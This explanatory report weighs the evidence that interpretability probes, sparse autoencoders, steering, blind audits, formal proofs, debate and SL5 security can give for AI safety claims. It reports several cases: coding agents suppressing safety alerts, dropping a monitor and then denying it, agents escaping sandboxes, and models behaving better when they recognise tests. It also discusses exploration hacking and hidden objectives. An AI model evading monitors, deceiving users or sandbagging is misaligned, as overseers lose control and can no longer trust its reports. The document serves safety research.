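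Google combined the probe with Flash and got lower error than with either method alone, although the margins of error were wide and overlapped. The probe classified the clear cases, and the roughly 8% of prompts with uncertain scores went to Flash. The Anthropic misuse classifier that uses the least compute, described in the previous section, has a similar design. According to the research digest *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026), Anthropic's probe uses activations from all of the model's layers and evaluates the answer along with the request, while Google's uses a single middle layer and evaluates only the request.

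Google has used these findings to deploy probes in versions of Gemini that serve the public. The accuracy figures come from test sets, so they do not show how much misuse the deployed probes catch. They support a claim that the service can screen all its traffic with little computation and stop many unsophisticated attempts, but not that it can stop a determined attacker. The selected probe missed more than 40% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

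### Probes for misalignment

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first of the company's four monitoring layers. Misalignment is harder to detect than misuse, partly because there are few real examples to train a probe on. A developer can write thousands of requests for malware, but it has to supplement its few real cases of a model pursuing its own aim with staged ones. Google's results show that a probe can do badly on inputs that differ from its training examples only in length, and a new kind of misalignment could differ far more.

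OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes catch unfamiliar kinds. Its frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic bypass the probes, so a safety case for either setting cannot count the probes as a safeguard.

More varied training examples might not close every gap. Haralambiev (2026) argues that probes for deception rely on a conflict inside the model between its true goals and what it says. A model that knows its behaviour is harmful and hides this may leave a trace of that conflict, but if it sees nothing wrong with its behaviour, there may be no conflict to detect. Mythos 5's attack on a security company could be an example. If the model believed its own claim that the internet was a simulation, even a perfect deception probe would have detected nothing during the attack.

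Reward hacking may be easier to detect, since it is common in training and developers can collect many real examples. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent confirmation would strengthen this claim considerably.

Training against a probe could teach a model to evade it, just as training against a chain-of-thought monitor can teach a model to hide its reasoning. According to the January digest, neither Google's nor Anthropic's work on misuse probes addressed this risk.

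### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only concepts that someone has labeled. To find unexpected concepts, researchers need a way to interpret activations without labels. Raw activations are hard to interpret because a model appears to represent far more concepts than its activation vector has entries, so each entry contributes to many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to split an activation vector into more readable parts, called features. In a standard version, the first half computes how active each feature is, and the second half uses the features to rebuild the original vector:

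f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. There are usually many times more features than entries in *h*, but training pushes the network to use only a few at once by minimising

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (total activity of the features).

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using too many features. The researcher sets λ to balance them. People or AI models then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. A feature might respond to insecure code or to fictional settings.

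The reconstruction is never exact, so the features leave out part of what the model computed. Each label is also a guess based on examples, and it may miss what the feature does in other contexts.

OpenAI used the method to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. OpenAI compared the model's features before and after the training and found a "misaligned persona" pattern that became more active when the misbehaviour appeared. The method's main advantage over a probe is that nobody had to know in advance that such a pattern existed.

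The evidence for sparse autoencoders is less favourable when they are used to detect a problem that someone can already describe. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that probes built on sparse-autoencoder features were worse than plain linear probes at recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The probes that Kramár and colleagues later built for Gemini use the model's activations directly.

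Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI reached a more positive result in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, where probes on sparse-autoencoder features beat probes on raw activations. The two results may be compatible, since the teams used different tasks and different ways of combining scores across tokens. But a developer that wants to use sparse autoencoders as a detector in a safety case should first show that they beat a plain probe on the same task. The forum post *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough* makes the broader point that being able to interpret something inside a model does not show that doing so improves safety more than simpler tests of behaviour.

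### Steering

A feature that is active during misbehaviour may not be causing it. Steering tests this by changing the activations while the model runs:

h_new = h + αv

Here *v* is a direction in activation space, such as a feature's direction, and α sets how far to move the activations along it. A positive α strengthens the pattern *v* represents, and a negative one weakens it. Researchers can also find a direction without a sparse autoencoder, by subtracting the model's average activations on one set of texts from its average on a contrasting set.

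OpenAI found that steering the model to increase the persona pattern's activity made it less aligned, and decreasing that activity made it more aligned. This is much better evidence that the pattern affects alignment than the correlation alone. Further training on correct information also moved the model back towards good behaviour.

A strong enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a model, so a steering result needs a comparison with equally strong pushes in random directions. If steering doesn't change the behaviour, the result is hard to interpret. The pattern may not matter, or the researchers may have used the wrong layer or too weak a push. The model may also compute the same thing in a second place where they didn't intervene.

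### Turning activations into text

Features and directions still need labels, whereas Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) produce written descriptions. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains that one part of an NLA converts an activation vector into text, and a second part tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Anthropic trains both parts with reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original.

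The text therefore has to contain information about the activation, or the second part could not rebuild it. But the reward does not directly require the text to be true, so training does little to remove invented details that do not harm the reconstruction. A second research digest, *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, reports that the explanations invent specific details and that recurring themes and claims are more trustworthy. The results also depend on which layer the researchers choose.

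Cost rules out running NLAs on everything a model does. An NLA can produce hundreds of tokens to describe one activation. At 300 tokens each, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer would take

10,000 × 300 = 3 million tokens.

Researchers have to choose which moments to examine, so they may miss a problem that appears elsewhere. According to the digest, NLAs are useful in pre-release audits as a source of hypotheses, provided that auditors confirm those hypotheses by another method.

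### Whether good behaviour depends on recognising the test

In published assessments of working models, interpretability has contributed most on the problem of evaluation awareness. A model's activations may show that it recognises a test even when its written reasoning does not mention one.

Anthropic applied NLAs to this question during its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer who is having an affair plans to shut it down, and it could blackmail the engineer. Opus 4.6 refused on ethical grounds and its visible reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across 16 evaluations, the rate of test recognition measured with NLAs exceeded 5% in 10, while the rate at which the model stated that it was being tested was near zero in most.

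These figures are good evidence that counting written statements underestimates how often a model recognises a test. They are weaker as estimates of the true rate, because NLA outputs can include fabrications. They also don't show that Opus 4.6 refused because it recognised the test, since an aversion to blackmail could explain the refusal.

To find out whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a developer has to change the recognition and see whether the behaviour changes. According to the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found internal directions associated with recognising a test and suppressed them during tests for misaligned behaviour. The model then misbehaved more often in some of these tests, so some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

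Suppose that in such an experiment a model misbehaves in 2% of runs normally, in 2% when researchers push its activations in random directions, and in 6% when they suppress the test-recognition direction. The 6% figure is the best guide of the three to how the model would behave if it believed the scenario was real, but it may be too low, because the steering may have removed only part of the recognition. If the rate had stayed at 2% under suppression, the researchers would have needed evidence that the steering had removed the recognition before concluding that recognition made no difference.

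OpenAI and Apollo Research tried a simpler intervention on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. They edited the models' written reasoning. According to The Decoder, covert actions became more common when the researchers removed statements about being in a test, and less common when they added them. This approach needs no interpretability methods, but it cannot alter a model's recognition of a test if the model never writes it down. The two approaches have different weaknesses but found effects in the same direction, which makes the general finding more credible than either experiment would alone.

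Interpretability has so far played a small part in Anthropic's risk reports. The February 2026 report lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" among seven kinds of evidence that Opus 4.6 could not undermine the company's alignment assessment. The others include tests of sabotage skills and checks on whether the model's written reasoning is faithful.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April report on Mythos Preview, uses interpretability where behavioural evidence is especially weak. The report considers a model that hides its aims for many months after release because it cannot risk getting caught. Such a model would give no warning signs, so their absence would prove little. Anthropic argues mainly that models up to Opus 4.6 were not skilled enough to hide their aims this way without earlier slips. It adds that the "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent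 models offers further reassurance. This work supports Anthropic's conclusion, but Anthropic would presumably have reached the same conclusion without it.

At OpenAI, interpretability contributes mainly through monitoring. In December 2026, OpenAI said it measures alignment through fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. It did not list investigating a model's internals separately.

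### Blind audits

A null result from any of these methods is useful evidence only if the method would probably have found an existing problem. Developers can measure this with a blind audit, an auditing game in which the searchers do not know what flaw to look for.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the system that scores its answers. Three of four auditing teams discovered the objective. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. The result shows that more access helps, but not that interpretability made the difference, because the successful teams also had the data. The May and June digest describes a common criticism that the sparse autoencoders served largely to search the training data for incriminating passages. If a developer's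 model has a real problem, its training data may contain no such passages.

Anthropic's NLAs partly address this criticism. According to the digest, auditing agents (AI models that carry out the investigation) succeeded without the training data when given NLAs, where agents limited to ordinary conversation failed.

In a broader set of trials on models with planted flaws, tools for examining the internals sometimes helped, but the auditing agent did best with tools that examined only the model's behaviour. Agents found flaws more easily when researchers had planted them through artificial documents rather than demonstrations of the behaviour, and further training to conceal a flaw made it harder to find. An audit that works on one type of planted flaw may therefore do poorly on another, and nobody knows which type a naturally occurring flaw would most resemble.

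The uncertainty affects how much evidence a clean audit provides. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden flaw, and auditors find 60% of planted flaws and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 4.3% by Bayes' rule.

Now suppose that only half of real flaws resemble the planted ones and that the auditors always miss the rest. They would find 30% of real flaws, and the chance after a clean audit would be

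(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7.2%.

A developer that reports a clean audit should also report how often the same auditors, with the same tools and time, found planted flaws of several types.

### What each method can support

The grades need a small extension to cover methods that developers apply before release, which do not run while the model is in service. In the table, such a method counts as in use if a developer applied it to a model that then went into service. It counts as measured only if there is also a published result on how reliably it works on models of that kind.

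| Method | What a positive finding supports | What a null finding supports | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for misuse | The request resembles known attacks | The request is probably not a familiar kind of attack | In use and measured |
| Probes for misalignment | The activity deserves a closer look | Little, until a developer publishes the recall | In use but unmeasured |
| Sparse autoencoders | A pattern exists that may explain the behaviour | Very little, because the features may leave the problem out | In use but unmeasured |
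| Steering | The behaviour depends on the direction, if random directions have less effect | Either the behaviour does not depend on it or the steering failed | In use but unmeasured |
| Activation-to-text methods | A recurring theme probably reflects something in the model | Little about the tokens and layers that nobody examined | In use but unmeasured |

In all these cases, positive findings are more useful than null ones because researchers can check them. If an NLA's output suggests that a model represents its scenario as a possible trap, researchers can steer against that representation or make the scenario more realistic. A null finding gives them no specific lead to follow. But a safety case mostly needs null findings, because its claims are usually that a model lacks some dangerous property. Interpretability is therefore currently better for refuting a safety case than for confirming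 one.

### Explaining an incident

Investigators of an incident start from a behaviour that has already occurred, so they do not have to prove that anything is absent. OpenAI plans to investigate the two cases, mentioned earlier, in which its coding agents weakened internal monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both cases.

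In one case, a researcher told an agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post anything in Slack while it searched a channel. The agent first decided that this rule did not apply to automatic safety alerts, then changed its decision and had them suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received an alert. In the other case, another agent had told an agent built on GPT-6 Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it weakened the instruction to monitoring "as appropriate", and the finished code did not include the monitor. When the user asked, Astra denied having removed it.

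OpenAI wants to know whether the models fail to understand why monitoring is important or tend to evade it. Both explanations fit the transcripts. The company plans to build paired evaluations, rerun the agents many times from the same point, and probe their internal activations. In a paired evaluation, the same job might involve a safety monitor in one version and an ordinary component in the other. If agents dropped both equally often, carelessness would be the better explanation.

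Activations could help most in judging whether Astra's denial was a lie or a mistake. If a pattern that reliably accompanies deception in other settings was active when Astra answered the user, that would suggest a lie. Its absence would be harder to interpret, because the pattern might not accompany this kind of deception. OpenAI has so far only announced its plans, so interpretability has not yet been used this way.

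Developers can easily prepare for such investigations by keeping the complete transcript, including instructions and tool results, and the exact version of the model. They do not need to store the model's activations, because running the same model on the same text reproduces them almost exactly. An outside investigator would also need access to the model's internals, because nobody can recover the activations from the transcript alone.

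## Methods that cannot yet support a claim

The safeguards described so far let a developer show that it has looked for harmful behaviour and blocked some of it, but not that a model has no harmful aims or that the best-equipped attackers would fail to steal its weights. Researchers hope to support these stronger claims with interpretability, formal proof, debate between models, and security against the most capable states. None of these four methods can support them yet, although some of their components are already running or on sale.

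### Interpretability as proof of absence

In its 2024 interpretability sketch, Anthropic wanted to establish that a model could not commit sabotage without setting off an alarm based on its internal features, the readable patterns that a sparse autoencoder extracts. It also wanted to establish that the model could not behave one way in tests and another in deployment without getting caught. The hypothetical developer would have to:

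1. Train sparse autoencoders on every layer of the model.
2. List concepts connected with sabotage, such as deception and secret plans, and find the features that match them, using a weaker model that it trusts to label them.
3. Monitor those features in deployment and end the session if one of high concern activates.
4. Steer the model into treating a test as unmonitored deployment, and check that its behaviour and scores stay the same.
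5. Try the whole procedure on models that colleagues have secretly made misaligned, and confirm that switching off the flagged features stops the harm.

The developer must also never train the model against these features, since that could teach it to avoid activating them.

A search that finds no harmful feature does not show that none exists. The autoencoder may have missed the feature, the feature may be mislabeled, or the harm may come from a combination of ordinary features. The model's internal patterns may also shift during a long task, so that the features no longer match its reasoning. The search can also raise false alarms, since a feature for harmful intent will probably activate whenever the model writes about a fictional villain.

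Anthropic proposed a way to limit the risk that an autoencoder misses features. Researchers would estimate how many training examples it takes to plant a reliable backdoor, and how many an autoencoder needs to learn a feature. If these numbers were 200 and 10, an autoencoder trained on 1% of the model's data would see about two of the backdoor examples, which is too few, but one trained on 10% would see about 20, which is enough. The developer could then argue that the autoencoder would have learned any feature at least as common as a planted backdoor. This assumes that naturally arising misalignment takes more examples than a deliberate backdoor, and Anthropic warned that the numbers might be impractical.

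The validation in the sketch also uses only three misaligned models. A procedure that catches just 37% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time (0.37³).

Developers have since used several parts of this plan. OpenAI runs activation probes, Anthropic has suppressed a model's recognition that it is being tested, and auditing agents have used a model's internals to find an objective planted in it. These results show that the tools can find some problems, but the claim depends on how often they miss one. Developers could estimate that rate with a blind trial on many models, misaligned in several different ways. If auditors found the problem in all of 59 such models and raised few false alarms on ordinary ones, the developer could say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of models with those kinds of misalignment. The developer would still need a reason to think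 that real misalignment resembles one of the kinds tested.

### Formal proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Suppose that a small program limits how many files an agent can delete in a day:

allowed = min(requested, 100)

If the agent requests 100 or fewer, the program allows that number, which is within the limit. If the agent requests more, the program allows 100. These two cases cover every possible request, whereas a tester could try only some of them.

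Proving that a large model is safe is harder because nobody can write the specification. Whether an answer causes serious harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, which are facts outside the program. The model also lacks the simple structure that made the proof above possible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and billions of learned weights determine the response to each. Anthropic thought it "probably infeasible" to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world.

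A proof about a simplified version of a model can be correct and still give the wrong figure for the deployed system. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) proves a bound for a language model that refines its work with the help of a verifier. The proof represents this process as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and δ stands for the model's average effective capability. But a real model may get worse as its context window fills up. If δ fell to a quarter of its assumed value, the bound would be four times as high.

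*Not Self-Decidable* (October 2026) gives a reason for caution about using a model to sort out which properties a verifier can check. When researchers reworded borderline properties without changing their meaning, Claude Opus changed its label 33% of the time and GPT-4o 44%. On properties that a panel of models had labelled unanimously, the rates were 5% and 7%.

Proofs about the software and hardware around a model are more promising. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a data centre divided into partitions that communicate through formally verified protocols. Such a proof does not depend on the model's aims and could remain valid when the developer installs a new model. But it covers only what its specification describes. At OpenAI, a proof that the sandboxes had no direct internet connection would have been correct, but the agents would still have got out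 through the package service.

A developer could use formal proof in a safety case by verifying the software that controls an agent's permissions and showing separately that the agent cannot act by any other route. This would support a narrow claim, such as that the agent cannot delete more than 100 files a day. The developer would still have to judge which limits would prevent serious harm.

### Debate

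Debate is meant to help people supervise a model whose work they cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards that side. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the idea to an agent that does AI research inside a company. It works for about 12 hours in an offline data centre, on a task that would take people one to two weeks, and sends back a paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The developer wants to show that the agent will not sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. The argument has four premises:

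1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps its error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

#### Whether training works

The best evidence for the first premise comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on difficult mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to fool it, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the judge also saw a critique from a second copy of the model, it remained much harder to fool. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. Training with the correct answers reached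 77.3%, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap.

The experiment needed a limit on the length of critiques. Without one, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. The authors think debate training probably leads models to fool the judge by default.

Even stable training does not show that the agent is playing as well as it can. It might avoid certain winning arguments so that training does not reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models fine-tuned to hold back can resist reinforcement learning, though simple monitors could detect them. Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to rule this out reliably and call it a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze the agent and train its opponent further. If the agent's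 reward does not drop much, the agent was probably not holding back.

#### Whether honesty wins

The main theoretical obstacle to the second premise is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a practical amount of time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that one debater break a claim into sub-claims and the other estimate the probability that each is true. The second debater can then cast doubt on an argument without locating the exact flaw.

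Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published a simpler protocol in October. Suppose that Alice claims that most papers in a field support an assumption, and that two-thirds of them do. If most of them in fact do not, she must have misreported at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of the papers. Her opponent, Bob, picks one at random from those she counts as support. His chance of picking a misreported one is at least

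(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

The debate continues on that paper in the same way, and a person judges only the last sub-claim. Over three rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the lie, so repeating the debate 300 times would expose it about 99% of the time. If each round has 99 papers, checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgements.

If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, one misreported paper would reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him win by showing this fragility. This rule keeps the debate manageable, but it also excludes some true claims, because a chain of reasoning in which each of 50 steps must hold is equally fragile. Much technical work has this form.

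Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better for these problems if it can access human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Both proofs concern an idealised game in which the human judgements are correct, so they do not show how a trained model will behave or how good its judges will be.

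#### How good the judges are

Two studies from October tested human judges. One, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. The result supports debate over a single adviser, but guessing would score 50%, so the judges were still wrong far too often for a developer to rely on them. Accuracy reached 65.3% when a group of judges cast weighted votes.

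Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, unnecessary length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A typical trick might have less effect, because the study used only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge. But training would also select for whatever sways the judge, and far more persistently. Judges' random errors tend to average out over training, but a consistent preference for jargon would teach the agent to use jargon.

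Training needs more judgements than people can give, so the sketch uses a model that imitates human judges. AI judges had mixed results in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

#### Deployment

The third premise has little direct evidence. Kenton and colleagues found that accuracy held up through long training, but all their problems came from the same collection, and a deployed research agent would meet new kinds of problem.

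The fourth premise depends on how many bad actions sabotage would require. Suppose it takes five, and the agent performs 1,000 actions in a run. At an error rate of 0.1%, the agent makes one error per run on average, and the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. At 1%, it makes ten on average, and the chance is about 97%. These figures assume that errors are independent, but an agent trying to cause harm could behave perfectly in most runs and concentrate its errors in one, while keeping the same average error rate.

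The premise also requires the data centre to contain the agent. OpenAI's agents got out of sandboxes in 2026, and its staff can give working agents access to company code and the internet. A developer would have to withdraw much of that access to use the argument.

Buhl and colleagues did not think the argument was strong with 2025 techniques. The newer work strengthens its first two premises but does not establish either. A related method is already in use. Li and colleagues note that large-scale training for mathematics has relied on one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise the criticism. This helps to train models that are better at mathematics, but it does not put a limit on a deployed agent's errors.

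The argument would become usable if a developer trained an agent by debate on realistic research tasks and checked its work against answers hidden from the debaters and judges. The error rate would have to be low enough to satisfy the fourth premise, and stay low when the developer trained the opponent further.

### Security against the most capable states

RAND's highest security level, SL5, would support the claim that even a top-priority operation by a leading state would probably fail to steal a model's weights. Its threat model also counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3.

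The argument has three parts. The weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside protected hardware, that hardware runs only approved software, and the approved software does not let the weights out. To support the second part, the hardware has to prove what it is running, which engineers call attestation. In a typical design, the chip computes a hash of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. An outside verifier sends the chip a random number *r*, and the chip returns

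signature = Sign(secret key, hash of software, r).

The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved versions before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. Attestation establishes which software is running, but the developer needs separate evidence that it is secure.

Some of the necessary hardware is commercially available. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can isolate their memory and verify code, but they depend on a protected area of a separate processor, the CPU, to do so. According to the SL5 standard's *security architecture*, commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, which a state could attempt by getting an agent into the building. Existing systems also don't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations into a forbidden one. For example, if a program is allowed to read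 the weights and to write a log, an attacker could make it write the weights into the log.

| Component | Availability |
|---|---|
| AI chips with memory isolation and code verification | On sale, but dependent on the CPU |
| One-way network links (data diodes) | On sale |
| AI chips that control their own isolation and check sequences of operations | Research design (Ascend-CC, 2024) |
| Data centre that combines partitions, data diodes and verified protocols | Proposed by RAND in August 2026 |
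| Complete SL5 protection for frontier AI | Draft standard, aiming for 2028 or 2029 |

Having the parts does not show that they work together in a data centre with many thousands of chips. A centre that serves customers has to send answers out, so it cannot block all outgoing data. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists prototypes of cluster-wide measures among its planned outputs.

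A developer could start to make the claim after an outside team with state-level skills and physical access to some of the machines had attacked a full-scale cluster while it ran a frontier model. The team would have to report what it tried and how far it got. Even then, the developer would be extrapolating to attackers with more people and more time.

### Whether to fund these methods now

Supporters of funding these methods now can argue that some take a long time to put in place. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because developers must plan these years ahead. The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, which would take far longer without advance preparation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme and warns that AI will increasingly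 help less well-funded attackers too. IFP, an American think tank, wants US agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

The existing evidence for inability arguments and for chain-of-thought monitoring is also getting weaker. If replacements take years to develop, a developer that waits for its current safeguards to fail will have none ready. Buhl and colleagues add that debate could help people check alignment research done by AI systems, so partial progress may be useful before the full safety case works.

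There is a case for spending first on safeguards already in use, because the failures of 2026 had simple causes, such as monitors and classifiers that were not running and an internet connection left open by mistake. Developers could have prevented or shortened these failures with methods they already had. Money spent measuring a monitor's recall could improve the next safety case, while trying to prove a model's aims may never produce a usable result.

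Testing existing methods and developing new ones compete little for money, because planting test incidents in a monitoring system costs far less than building a secure data centre. They do compete for some of the same people, such as interpretability researchers who could either measure existing probes or work on proofs of absence. Measuring the probes seems the better use of their time for now, since OpenAI already relies on them without a published recall. Work on high-security buildings and chips is harder to postpone, because a developer that starts late cannot make up the time by spending more.
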